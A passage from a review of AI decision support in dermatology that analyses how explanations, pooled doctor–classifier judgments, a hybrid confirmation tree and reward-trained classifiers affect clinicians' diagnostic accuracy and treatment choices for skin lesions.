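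The doctors' changes often made the list of features more accurate but not the verdicts. Furby and colleagues conclude that the program relied on different features from the doctors. In the 2022 version of the Heidelberg classifier, anyone can work out how removing a feature affects the verdict, because the verdict depends only on whether the program finds at least two features. In Furby's program, a network has learned the link between features and verdict, so a doctor can only discover it by moving sliders and watching the verdict, which few busy clinicians are likely to do.

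Furby and colleagues also argue that the sliders kept doctors from trusting the program too much. On the 88 occasions when doctors left the sliders alone, they agreed with the program 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the photographs. On the 32 occasions when they moved a slider, they agreed with the program's first verdict 65.6% of the time. But doctors presumably moved a slider because the verdict already looked wrong to them, so the disagreement came first. Agreement above 70% does not prove excessive trust either, since the same difficult photographs may have misled both the doctors and the program. The researchers' larger study, with 104 people, used blackjack as its task and has little bearing on skin diagnosis.

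### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce explanations in dermatologists' vocabulary without expensive expert annotation. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that measures three features of a lesion by formula. For asymmetry, it flips the picture of the lesion, subtracts the flipped version from the original and divides the total difference by the lesion's area. It measures border irregularity as the average curvature of the outline, and colour variation as the spread of hue, saturation and brightness. A language model, DeepSeek, then turns the measurements and matching phrases such as "blue-gray areas" into a written report. Three dermatologists rated the system's interpretability at 4.60 out of 5 on average. This rating is encouraging about the style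 of the reports, but the 2022 experiment showed that clinicians can think more highly of a program without diagnosing more accurately.

When a language model examines the picture itself, its explanation depends on what it has seen. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) evaluated language models that accept images and found them markedly less accurate on real consultation cases than on public test sets. It traced most of their wrong diagnoses to visual features that the models missed or misread, and fewer to faulty reasoning. A model can therefore write a logical argument about a feature that isn't there. A dermatologist can catch this by looking at the lesion, at least when the text is specific, but a layperson usually cannot.

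The experiment by Xu and colleagues, which compared laypeople with primary care physicians, fits this account. The journal version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Of the four displays, written explanations helped laypeople most when the classifier was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. MIT IMES's summary, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, attributes the laypeople's gains largely to deference. Laypeople also found explanations more convincing when the text was vague or generic. This is a problem if explanations are meant to help people judge the advice, because a vague explanation gives the reader nothing to check.

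Wrong advice did not mislead the physicians in the same way, according to MIT IMES. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the department where Xu works, more cautiously describes an effect that weakens sharply with clinical training but does not vanish. Training is probably part of the reason for the difference. Another part is that the physicians had the harder task and started with few correct diagnoses, so wrong advice had few to change. Researchers would have to give both groups the same task to separate the effect of training from that of starting accuracy.

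Specialists can be misled too. In the CORA experiment, physicians dropped correct answers for wrong ones that the cited sources seemed to support. Discussing that experiment, Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can concern the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence that would establish the answer. Dermoscopic features have the same limitation. A dermatologist who checks an outlined area and finds black dots has confirmed the feature but not the diagnosis, since some nevi have black dots too, and a feature that is really there can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

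### Acceptance or persuasion

The main result from 2022, that explanations raised trust but not accuracy, can be read favourably or unfavourably. On the favourable reading, trust makes doctors more likely to use a helpful tool. Küper's experiment showed that experienced dermatologists often ignore AI advice that would have corrected them. Explanations that make such doctors more willing to consider the advice could improve care over months of use, even if a single session with 15 images shows no gain. Relying more on the program would also have made clinicians more accurate in the 2022 study itself, because it was right more often than they were.

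The unfavourable reading is that the explanations persuaded clinicians without improving their judgment. Clinicians trusted the program's uncertain predictions as much as its certain ones, and their agreement with it rose for wrong predictions as well as right ones. The rise for wrong predictions, from 63.0% to 67.9%, was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval, from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, includes both no effect and a worrying one.

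With only two possible diagnoses, a little algebra can help choose between the readings. Agreement counts the answers that followed right advice plus those that followed wrong advice. Accuracy counts the answers that followed right advice plus those that rejected wrong advice. The number of wrong predictions is the same with and without explanations, so each answer that changes from rejecting wrong advice to following it raises agreement by one and lowers accuracy by one. Therefore:

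**change in accuracy − change in agreement = −2 × change in the share of answers that followed wrong advice**

In the 2022 experiment, accuracy rose by 0.9 points and agreement by 2.4. Accuracy therefore rose 1.5 points less than agreement, which means that the share of answers following wrong advice rose by about 0.75 points. In the eye-tracking study, accuracy rose by 2.8 points and agreement by about 1.9, from 644 to 658 of the 753 diagnoses with eye-tracking data. This suggests that the share following wrong advice fell by nearly half a point. If so, the dermatologists in this later study used the explanations to judge the advice, not simply to accept it. Both changes are tiny, and the later study's agreement figures cover only some of its diagnoses, so this is a hint at most. On the present evidence, persuasion explains the 2022 results better, and the later results are consistent with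 a small improvement in judgment.

Whether explanations increase trust in general or improve judgment matters most where the program is less accurate. In the eye-tracking study, the classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 86.5% on its own test images to 76.9% on images from a clinic left out of its training data. If explanations increase trust in general, they could do harm at such a clinic, because doctors would follow a less accurate program just as readily. If they improve judgment, doctors there should notice that the features in the explanations don't match the lesions. Neither study tested readers on images from the unfamiliar clinic, which would have been more revealing.

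### Teaching with a heatmap

People can also use what they learn from an explanation without the program. Tschandl and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a clue they found in Grad-CAM heat maps. They already knew that people often misdiagnose pigmented actinic keratoses and that classifiers do better. The ratio of heat in the skin around a lesion to heat inside it averaged 0.48 for predictions of actinic keratosis and 0.32 for other diagnoses. The network was evidently using the surrounding skin, and the researchers suggested that it was responding to sun damage, which causes these lesions and is always present around them.

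The map could not establish this, because it showed only which areas the network had used. The researchers supplied the reason from their medical knowledge and tested whether it helped people. They gave fourth-year medical students with no training in skin cancer detection a 30-minute lecture on dermoscopy and then a test of 25 images, six of them actinic keratoses. The lecturer then told the students to look for sun damage around the lesion, and they retook the test. Among the 189 students who answered more than half the questions, recognition of actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Accuracy over all seven diagnoses rose from 55.2% to 59.1%.

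No comparison group repeated the test without the clue, so part of the gain could come from seeing the images a second time. That part was probably small. The 14.8-point gain on six of the 25 images adds about 3.6 points to overall accuracy, which is nearly the whole improvement, so the students barely improved on the other 19. They also didn't simply answer "actinic keratosis" more often at the expense of other diagnoses, because that would have lowered their accuracy on those 19 images.

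The clue may not work as well elsewhere. Some of the images in the collection came from a practice in Queensland whose patients typically had chronic sun damage. In a clinic like that, many benign lesions are also on sun-damaged skin, so the clue would separate the diagnoses less well. The students also took the second test within minutes of hearing the clue, so the experiment did not measure whether they remembered it later.

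Persuasion cannot explain this gain, since the students had no AI advice when they answered. The experiment also shows a drawback of explanations that use only dermatologists' existing terms. Chanda and colleagues trained their 2022 classifier to focus on the areas dermatologists had outlined, and they treated attention to the surrounding skin as a fault. That is reasonable for telling melanomas from nevi, where they consider the surrounding skin uninformative. But a classifier for actinic keratoses trained in the same way, with a list of features that left out sun damage, would probably learn to ignore the clue that helped the students. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but accept it because, they argue, doctors can verify explanations in familiar terms.

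## Combining judgments made separately

Doctors who see a classifier's advice sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis because of it, whether or not the advice comes with an explanation. One way to prevent this is to have the doctor and the classifier diagnose the lesion separately, then combine their answers with a fixed rule.

The idea of combining separate judgments comes from research on pooling human judgments. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, applied three voting rules to radiologists' separate readings of mammograms. Every rule detected more cancers than single radiologists, with fewer false alarms. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that the merged diagnoses of just two physicians were more accurate than one physician's.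 For pigmented skin lesions, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, report that non-experts were right 58.6% of the time alone, 64.9% in simulated groups of four and 68.5% in groups of eight, about the same as single experts (68.4%). Pooling works because people make partly different mistakes, so they agree on the right answer more often than on any one wrong answer.

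### One dermatologist and one classifier

Hekler, Utikal and colleagues (2019), in *Superior skin cancer classification by the combination of human and artificial intelligence*, combined the separate judgments of a dermatologist and a convolutional network. They trained the network on 11,444 dermoscopic images in five diagnostic categories. The network and 112 dermatologists from 13 German university hospitals then separately classified 300 lesions with biopsy results. Haggenmüller, Maron and colleagues (2021), in *Skin cancer classification via convolutional neural networks*, describe what is evidently the same group, 67 of whom were junior clinicians.

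The researchers merged the answers with gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The method used both diagnoses and how certain the dermatologist and the network were. Such a method can learn from cases with known diagnoses when, for example, a dermatologist's confident diagnosis should outweigh an uncertain one from the network.

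| Judge | Correct among five diagnoses | Sensitivity for malignancy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 42.9% | – | – |
| Network | 81.6% | 86.1% | 89.2% |
| Combination | 83.0% | 89.0% | 84.0% |

In the five-way diagnosis, the combination beat the network alone by about four images in 300. *'Man With Machine' Approach to Diagnosing Skin Cancer Lesions* (Campen, 2019) reports that this lead was not statistically significant, although the gain in sensitivity was. That gain came with a loss of specificity, a trade that can also be made by lowering the network's threshold, so it is more informative to compare the two at equal sensitivity. When the network alone caught 89% of the malignant lesions, its specificity was 81.5%, so the dermatologists' answers added 2.5 points. This benefit is small, but it is surprising that dermatologists who were right 43% of the time could help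 a network that was right 82% of the time.

A trained rule can do this because it can learn how much weight to give each judge's answer. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) describes a simpler way to do so, tested on everyday photographs. The person gives only a label, and the rule weighs it by that person's record with each class. Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a 30% probability of melanoma and 70% of nevus, and a doctor says "melanoma". This doctor has said "melanoma" for 80% of past melanomas and 25% of past nevi, so the label is 3.2 times as likely for a melanoma as for a nevus. That raises the odds of melanoma from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 1.37, a probability of 58%. The calculation assumes that the two judges err independently. In the paper's tests, combined answers could be more accurate than both the person's and the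 model's, even when the person was the less accurate of the two.

### Groups of readers and a classifier

Tschandl and colleagues used a simpler rule in their 2020 study, with no training at all. They took 600 images that at least three readers had diagnosed and simulated small groups as follows:

1. For each image, the program drew three to five of the stored diagnoses at random.
2. The most common diagnosis became the group's answer, with ties broken at random.
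3. The program repeated the draw 30 times and recorded how often the group was right.
4. To add the classifier, it turned the votes into percentages and averaged them with the classifier's probabilities for the seven classes.

On average, single readers were right on 64.8% of the images, groups on 73.7%, and the classifier on 76.9%. Groups and the classifier combined were right on 81.0% (95% confidence interval 78.2 to 83.9). The gain over groups alone is well supported, but the four-point gain over the classifier is less certain because the classifier's score is also an estimate.

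In the main experiment, by contrast, individual readers who saw the classifier's probabilities did no better than the classifier. The difference cannot be attributed to separate judgments alone, because the simulation used three to five people per image and the researchers did not test combining one reader with the classifier.

In a hypothetical example of averaging, a doctor and a classifier each estimate the probability that a lesion is a melanoma rather than a nevus, and any probability above 50% counts as melanoma.

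| Lesion | Truth | Doctor | Classifier | Average | Merged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Melanoma | 40% | 80% | 60% | Right |
| B | Nevus | 30% | 60% | 45% | Right |
| C | Melanoma | 35% | 45% | 40% | Wrong |
| D | Melanoma | 5% | 80% | 42.5% | Wrong |

The doctor is wrong about lesion A and the classifier is wrong about lesion B, but averaging their judgments gives the right answer both times because each was less confident when wrong. Both are wrong about lesion C, so averaging cannot help. On lesion D, the doctor's confident error cancels out the classifier's right answer. Cases like C become more common when the doctor's and classifier's errors are correlated, and cases like D when one is much less accurate but gets equal weight.

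### A second doctor for disagreements

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the "hybrid confirmation tree", a rule that needs neither probabilities nor training. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that answer is final.

The researchers tested the rule on ten published datasets, which together held about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks ranging from assessing colonoscopy videos to spotting fake hotel reviews. For each case, they applied the rule to every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI, and counted how often the final answer was right. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.7 to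 5.3).

Two of the datasets concern skin cancer. One comes from the three-round study of melanomas and nevi that Chanda and colleagues ran in 2022 and published in 2024. The tree's balanced accuracy was 3.3 points higher (1.0 to 5.7) than that of clinicians with the program's advice, and about 3 points higher (0.5 to 4.7) than that of clinicians with the explained advice. Clinicians with the program's advice scored 72.3%, so the tree presumably reached about 76%, below the program's own 81%. In the other dataset, 20 dermatologists judged whether 24 lesions needed a biopsy. The tree's advantage was 4.7 points, but with an interval of −3.3 to 12.1, this result is weak evidence by itself.

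The tree's advantage comes from the cases where person and AI disagree. The table gives averages over all ten datasets.

| When they disagreed | Share of all cases | Right after seeing the advice | Right after the tiebreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Multiplying the shares shows that they resolved about 17.5 disagreements correctly per 100 cases, compared with about 21 for the tiebreakers.

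Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two faults in how people take advice: reluctance to change their minds, and inability to tell good advice from bad. They measure the second by d′, which is *z*(share of right advice followed) minus *z*(share of wrong advice followed), counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's own judgment. Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who followed 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice would score about 1, and someone who could not tell them apart would score 0. The averages in the table give about 0.4. The 12 German dermatologists in the 2019 experiment, who followed 46% of right advice and 39% of wrong advice, score about 0.2. Küper's 223 dermatologists, who followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, score below zero. Asking a second doctor for a diagnosis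 avoids relying on doctors' weak ability to tell good advice from bad.

The tree's accuracy was 10.4 points higher than that of advised people when the AI was right, but 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong. By the break-even formula used earlier for advice, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI was wrong on about 47% of cases. The AI was wrong on 23% of cases in these data, which leaves some margin, but a classifier used in an unfamiliar clinic could have an error rate much closer to 47%.

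The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the tree can call on a second clinician, and did so in 33% of cases in the data from Chanda's study. Some of the gain must come from that clinician and not from keeping the judgments separate. A fairer comparison would be with a doctor who sees the advice and asks a colleague whenever they still disagree with it, but the researchers did not simulate this.

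Berger and colleagues show that the choice of colleague matters. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, they sorted participants into three groups by unaided accuracy. With a strong tiebreaker, the tree beat advice by 17 points for weak first judges and 5.6 for strong ones. With a weak tiebreaker, it did 1 to 3 points worse than advice. They therefore suggest reserving senior doctors for tiebreaks, so that their time goes to disputed cases.

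Among Chanda's clinicians, the best third gained 8.4 points from the tree compared with advice, the middle third gained 1.2 and the weakest third gained nothing. This looks odd because the weakest clinicians gained most across the five datasets together. Regression to the mean probably explains part of the difference. The researchers ranked clinicians by their unaided answers, about 14 each, and then used the same answers as the first opinion in the tree. Any luck in those answers therefore carried over into the tree's results but not into the later round with advice.

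### When pooling beats the better judge

For a clinic with a good classifier, beating the average doctor is a low bar. The harder test is whether the merged answer beats the classifier alone. In an earlier paper, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive the rule's accuracy. If each doctor is right with probability *d* and the classifier with probability *c*, and their errors are independent:

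**accuracy = *dc* + *d*²(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)*cd***

The terms cover the three ways to reach a right answer: the first doctor and the classifier are both right, only the first doctor is right and the second doctor agrees, or only the classifier is right and the second doctor agrees. The researchers also give a version for correlated errors, in which the classifier and the second doctor agree with the first doctor more often than their accuracy alone would explain. The table applies both versions to invented figures.

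| Situation | Each doctor | Classifier | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 75% | 80% | 86.3% |
| Correlated errors (Cohen's kappa 0.5) | 75% | 80% | 78.4% |
| Independent errors, weaker doctors | 60% | 80% | 74.4% |

When the doctors and the classifier have similar accuracies and make independent errors, the tree is clearly more accurate than the classifier. Correlated errors or weaker doctors are each enough to make the tree less accurate than the classifier, though it still beats a single doctor. If the classifier is 80% accurate and all errors are independent, the doctors must be right more than two-thirds of the time for the tree to beat the classifier.

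In the skin studies, too, pooling gained more when people were nearly as accurate as the classifier. Tschandl's groups were three percentage points less accurate than the classifier, and pooling gained four points over it. Hekler's dermatologists were 39 points behind, and pooling gained about one, even with a trained rule. In the reanalysis of ten datasets, the tree did worse than explained advice in three comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time, so a second person's tiebreak was little better than chance.

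Real errors are also correlated. Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six datasets, including two sets of 100 skin images, each with 20 melanomas. One set had been judged by 157 dermatologists and the other by 145. The tree beat a majority vote of three dermatologists by 10.4 points on dermoscopic images and 8.5 on ordinary photographs. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with one another more than with the classifier, which explains why replacing a third human vote with the classifier helped. However, the classifier alone beat the tree in all six datasets.

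The skin results should be read with caution because the researchers set the classifier's threshold to maximise the tree's plain accuracy. With 80 benign lesions in 100, this favours thresholds that make the tree less likely to call a lesion melanoma. The researchers partly address this concern by showing that in every dataset some threshold gave the tree both a higher true positive rate and fewer false alarms than the majority vote.

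Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, identify a case where gains are guaranteed, which is when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human's, so that each tends to be right where the other is wrong. On skin images, the errors seem to tend toward positive correlation. The experienced dermatologists whom Cino and colleagues tested were barely better than chance on images that five networks had all misclassified.

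### Objections

All these results come from stored answers by doctors who worked alone and did not know that a rule would merge their diagnoses with anyone else's. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and a program had disagreed, and might look harder or try to guess who gave which diagnosis. A first doctor who expects a program to check the answer might take less care. The stored answers also share the limits of the studies that produced them, almost all of which Haggenmüller and colleagues found to be "highly artificial", with one image per lesion. Neither paper on the confirmation tree addresses this objection, and only a trial with doctors who know they are using the rule could settle it.

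Any rule for settling disagreements involves a judgment about which errors matter. A tiebreak treats a missed melanoma and a needless excision as equally bad. Berger and colleagues reply that a clinic can set the classifier's threshold to match its priorities. At a threshold of zero, the classifier always says "cancer", so the tree does too if either doctor suspects it. At the other extreme, the classifier never says "cancer", so both doctors must suspect it. Errors shared by the first doctor and the classifier are harder to fix, because the rule accepts their agreement without a further look. In the invented example with correlated errors, both are wrong on about 14% of lesions, compared with 5% if their errors were independent.

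Combining judgments is harder when there are more than two possible diagnoses. The second doctor may offer a third answer, and Berger and colleagues expect that the tree would still work, but they have not tested this. Averaging always yields an answer, but it may be one that neither judge preferred. If a doctor gives 50% to nevus and 45% to benign keratosis, and a classifier gives 50% to melanoma and 45% to benign keratosis, the average favours benign keratosis, which might be a sensible compromise or might lead to a melanoma being missed.

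In such a case it is unclear who made the diagnosis. Berger and colleagues consider it an advantage of the tree that at least one person always approves the final answer and can be held accountable, as the European Union's AI Act and public expectations require. They add that doctors who diagnose alone first keep practising their skills, which is plausible but cannot be tested with the ten datasets.

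But the person who approves the merged answer may not be the patient's own doctor. Based on the figures for disagreements, the second person sides with the AI against the first in about 22 of every 100 cases, and is wrong in about 7 of those. In a clinic, the overruled doctor may be the only one who has examined the patient. If that doctor must accept the result, responsibility falls on a colleague who may have seen only a picture. If the doctor may reject it, the merged answer is just more advice, which doctors can ignore even when it is right.

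## Experiments on treatment decisions and reward tables

A doctor who acts on the most probable diagnosis treats every mistake as equally bad. A lesion with a 20% chance of being a melanoma is probably harmless, but few dermatologists would leave it alone. A missed melanoma can kill the patient, while removing a harmless mole means a small operation and a scar. A reward table makes these differences explicit by scoring each possible decision for each possible true diagnosis.

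### Expected reward

The scores below are invented. The last column applies them to a lesion with a 20% chance of being a melanoma and an 80% chance of being a nevus.

| Decision | Score if melanoma | Score if nevus | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excise | +10 | −2 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−2) = **+0.4** |
| Monitor | −6 | 0 | 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = **−1.2** |
| Leave alone | −30 | +1 | 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 1 = **−5.2** |

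The expected reward of a decision is the average of its scores, weighted by the probability of each diagnosis. Excision has the highest expected reward here, although four in five such lesions are harmless. Monitoring a melanoma carries only a moderate penalty because the doctor will probably notice a change within months.

Repeating the calculation for other probabilities gives two cutoffs. With these scores, it is best to leave the lesion alone if the probability of melanoma is below 4%, monitor it between 4% and 11%, and excise it above 11%. Doubling the penalty for leaving a melanoma alone, from −30 to −60, would lower the 4% cutoff to just under 2% and would not change the 11% cutoff.

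Advice affects treatment only if it moves the probability of melanoma across a cutoff. Deacon, Smith and Judson-Torres (2021), in *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis*, set out this reasoning for laboratory tests. It applies equally to classifiers, which can improve many diagnoses without changing treatment. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and the 11% cutoff to odds of 1 to 8. Advice would therefore have to halve the odds of melanoma before the doctor should monitor the lesion instead of excising it, and cut them to a sixth before the doctor should leave it alone.

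### Training a classifier with a reward table

Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, built a reward table into the classifier. They started with a convolutional network trained on HAM10000 in the usual way. This network had a balanced accuracy of 77.8% on the 1,511 test images of the 2018 ISIC challenge, but it recognised only 61.4% of melanomas.

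Three expert dermatologists, all members of the research team, then agreed on a table of rewards and penalties for the seven diagnoses. The scores depended on the type of cancer, since the researchers considered a missed melanoma worse than other missed skin cancers. The program learned from the table by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out answers and adjusts itself according to the rewards they earn:

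1. The original network analyses an image and passes on its feature vector and its seven probabilities.
2. A much smaller network converts these into seven "Q-values", each an estimate of the reward for giving that diagnosis.
3. The program usually gives the diagnosis with the highest Q-value. About one time in five it picks an answer at random, so that it also learns what the alternatives earn.
4. The table scores the answer, and the training algorithm moves the Q-value closer to that score.

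Sensitivity rose from 61.4% to 79.5% for melanoma and from 79.6% to 87.1% for basal cell carcinoma. The ordinary network had called most of the newly recognised melanomas nevi. Balanced accuracy rose slightly, to 79.2%.

The total number of wrong answers also rose, from 298 to 333. The percentages imply that the reward-trained model recognised 31 more melanomas and 7 more basal cell carcinomas, but gave about 73 fewer right answers on the other 1,247 images. That is roughly two extra errors elsewhere for each additional cancer recognised, which most clinics would presumably accept. Balanced accuracy weights all seven classes equally, so it doesn't show the rise in total errors.

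Barata and colleagues also report that the training reduced overconfidence. They measured uncertainty by Shannon entropy:

**entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p***

Here *p* is the probability of each diagnosis and the sum runs over all seven. Entropy is zero if one diagnosis has 100%, and 2.81 bits if all seven are equally likely. The median rose from 0.30 bits, roughly a 95% to 5% split between two diagnoses, to 1.46 bits, roughly a split of 55%, 25% and 20% among three. For wrong answers it rose from 1.13 to 1.81 bits. However, uncertainty fell for melanomas that the new model recognised.

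This is good evidence that the reward-trained model spread its percentages more widely, but weaker evidence that they were better calibrated. The ordinary network's wrong answers also stood out more, with a median 0.83 bits above its overall median, compared with 0.35 bits for the reward-trained model. The new percentages might therefore be less helpful for spotting doubtful predictions.

### Dermatologists using the adjusted percentages

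Between November 2022 and February 2023, 89 dermatologists completed 613 tests on DermaChallenge, the website from the 2020 study. Each test had ten images: two melanomas, three nevi and one from each of the other five classes. For each image, the dermatologists gave a diagnosis and chose to dismiss, monitor, excise or locally treat the lesion, first alone and then with one model's probabilities for each class.

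| Share of answers | Alone | With the ordinary network | With the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management, all lesions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Best management, melanomas | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

The net gain in diagnosis was 12.0 points with the reward-trained model (95% confidence interval 8.8 to 15.1) and 7.3 points with the ordinary model (4.6 to 10.2). The difference was largest for melanoma. The reward-trained model raised the share of melanomas that dermatologists chose to excise by 16 points, while the ordinary model did not raise it significantly. Even without AI, dermatologists chose to excise more melanomas than they recognised, so some of them were already acting on suspicion rather than on their leading diagnosis.

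Two features of the design favour the reward-trained model. The tests contained 1.5 nevi per melanoma, compared with more than five in the full test set and far more in ordinary practice, so a model that calls more nevi melanoma loses little in such a test. The researchers also counted dismissal as the only right choice for a benign lesion, so a dermatologist who monitored an odd-looking nevus scored no better than one who dismissed a melanoma. This scoring is somewhat surprising in a study about unequal errors, although the separate results for melanoma partly make up for it.

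Barata and colleagues suggest that dermatologists improved because the model was less overconfident. A simpler explanation is that the model correctly identified melanoma more often and readers followed it, as readers in 2020 had followed the top-ranked diagnosis. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The adjusted percentages reflect the penalties in the table as well as the likelihood of each diagnosis, so a figure of 40% for melanoma presumably no longer means that about 40 in 100 such lesions are melanomas. A doctor who reads it as a plain probability and applies a low cutoff for excision counts the harm of a missed melanoma twice.

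### Rewards compared with simple cutoffs

A clinic can also account for some errors being worse than others by keeping the ordinary network and lowering the probability at which it acts. Barata and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations, using rewards and cutoffs from ten experts. Both did better than acting directly on the ordinary network's answer.

When the only choices were excision and dismissal, the face-value rule selected excision for 68.4% of melanomas, the experts' cutoffs for 85.4% and the reward-trained model for 82.5%. The difference between the experts' cutoffs and the reward-trained model was not statistically significant. When the researchers added local treatment, which suits actinic keratoses, as a third choice, the experts' cutoffs selected the wrong treatment for 5.2% of the 307 malignant lesions, compared with 13.4% for the reward-trained model and 21.8% for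 the face-value rule.

The reward-trained model did best in a simulation of care for high-risk patients with many moles. The data covered 524 patients with 7,375 lesions, including 55 melanomas, all at a very early stage. For this task, the researchers trained the model on each patient's lesions as a set and scaled each lesion's features by the patient's average, much as a dermatologist compares a mole with its neighbours.

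| Rule | Melanomas excised (of 55) | Patients losing more than three benign lesions (of 524) |
|---|---|---|
| Network at face value | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median cutoffs | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest cutoffs | 27 | 98 |
| Reward-trained model | 34 | 23 |

The model would have monitored another 11 melanomas and dismissed 10. To do this, it would have monitored 3,045 benign lesions, nearly six per patient, which would require many repeat photographs. Some of its advantage may also come from its training data, because the researchers trained it on other patients from the same collection, whereas the network behind the cutoffs was trained on HAM10000. On this evidence, a clinic has little reason to prefer reinforcement learning to cutoffs for single lesions, since it can change cutoffs without retraining a model.

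### Physicians reconsidering their own patients

The simulations assume that someone carries out the model's choice. In 2020 Tschandl and colleagues tested whether advice would change real decisions that doctors had made. They searched the records of the Medical University of Vienna for lesions that physicians had examined in person and excised between April and September 2019. All 79 lesions had a pathology report, and they included 23 basal cell carcinomas, 15 melanomas and 21 nevi.

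Eight dermatologists and three residents reviewed their own past cases on a screen, with the patient's age and sex, the site of the lesion, the available photographs and the classifier's probability for each diagnostic category. Nobody told them that they had treated these patients or what they had decided. They chose a diagnosis and either excision, monitoring or no intervention, with no time limit.

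With the AI's help, the physicians switched from excision to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions on benign lesions. The number of malignant lesions they wrongly switched from excision to monitoring did not rise. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0% (p = 0.029).

The sample is so small that, if the 45 decisions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share that changed would run from about 8% to 29%. No group reconsidered its cases without the AI, so a second look may explain some of the changes. Because every lesion had already been excised, the experiment could show needless operations avoided but not cancers found among lesions that doctors had left alone. The seven patients would still have needed a return visit, so monitoring would have only delayed some excisions.

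### Whose preferences the table should hold

The tables in the 2023 study came only from dermatologists. In an announcement from MedUni Vienna, Harald Kittler, one of the three who wrote the original table, described the result as helping physicians make decisions "tailored to individual patients", but the tables did not include patients' preferences. Barata and colleagues name this as a limitation and propose that doctors and patients write the tables together.

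Dermatologists at the same hospital can act very differently. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, followed biopsies at a New York cancer centre. Among the five dermatologists who contributed most of the lesions, all specialists in skin cancer, the number of biopsies per melanoma ranged from 1.9 to 16.9. Some of this spread must come from differences between their patients. Schreieder, Zenderowski and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Patient's Age and Physician's Professional Background*, found at a German university hospital that the number of procedures per melanoma fell as patients got older. It also depended on who had referred the patients, and referrals from university dermatologists were the most accurate. The ratio is therefore an imperfect guide to a doctor's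 values, and Deacon and colleagues consider clinicians' personal cutoffs "inherently imprecise and inconsistent".

A cutoff of *t* treats one missed melanoma as equal in harm to (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* needless biopsies. Marchetti and colleagues treat 2% to 20% as the relevant range. One missed melanoma counts as much as 49 needless biopsies at a 2% cutoff, 19 at 5% and 4 at 20%.

The choice of cutoff within that range matters for small moles. *Melanoma Detection in Pigmented Lesions ≤ 6 mm Selected for Excision*, a 2026 study, reports 51 melanomas among 692 excised lesions of 4 mm or less, about 7%. A doctor with a cutoff of 5% would excise a lesion with that average risk, but the invented table above would favour monitoring it.

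Patients have reasons to prefer a different reward table. Someone who has lost a relative to melanoma may prefer excision at a 2% risk, and someone with a doubtful spot on the face may accept more risk to avoid a scar. Monitoring is a good choice only for a patient who will come back. Health systems also pay for false alarms. A 2023 commentary, *AI-based skin cancer detection*, discusses an app whose users had more benign lesions diagnosed than other people did, with higher total costs. But the cost per cancer or precancer found was roughly comparable to that of dermatologists' examinations.

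These interests conflict, which may be why professional bodies hesitate to set a number. According to *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 review, the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology avoided setting a minimum accuracy for skin apps, citing risk–benefit reasons. The most defensible arrangement is probably for the classifier to report plain, well-calibrated probabilities and for the doctor and patient to apply the cutoff. The people affected then make the value judgment and can revise it during a consultation.

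Preferences built into a model's training are harder to change. Barata and colleagues also found that changing their reward table made little difference or worsened the results. If that holds generally, retraining a model on each patient's own table would not help much.

Doctors' survey answers suggest that they already weigh errors unequally. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026) cites an earlier survey about AI advice that contradicts a dermatologist's first impression. In it, 76% of respondents said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion that looked benign if AI called it malignant, and 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy a suspicious lesion if AI called it benign. Doctors who behave this way will find some extra cancers with AI but will avoid few operations.

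### Work since 2023

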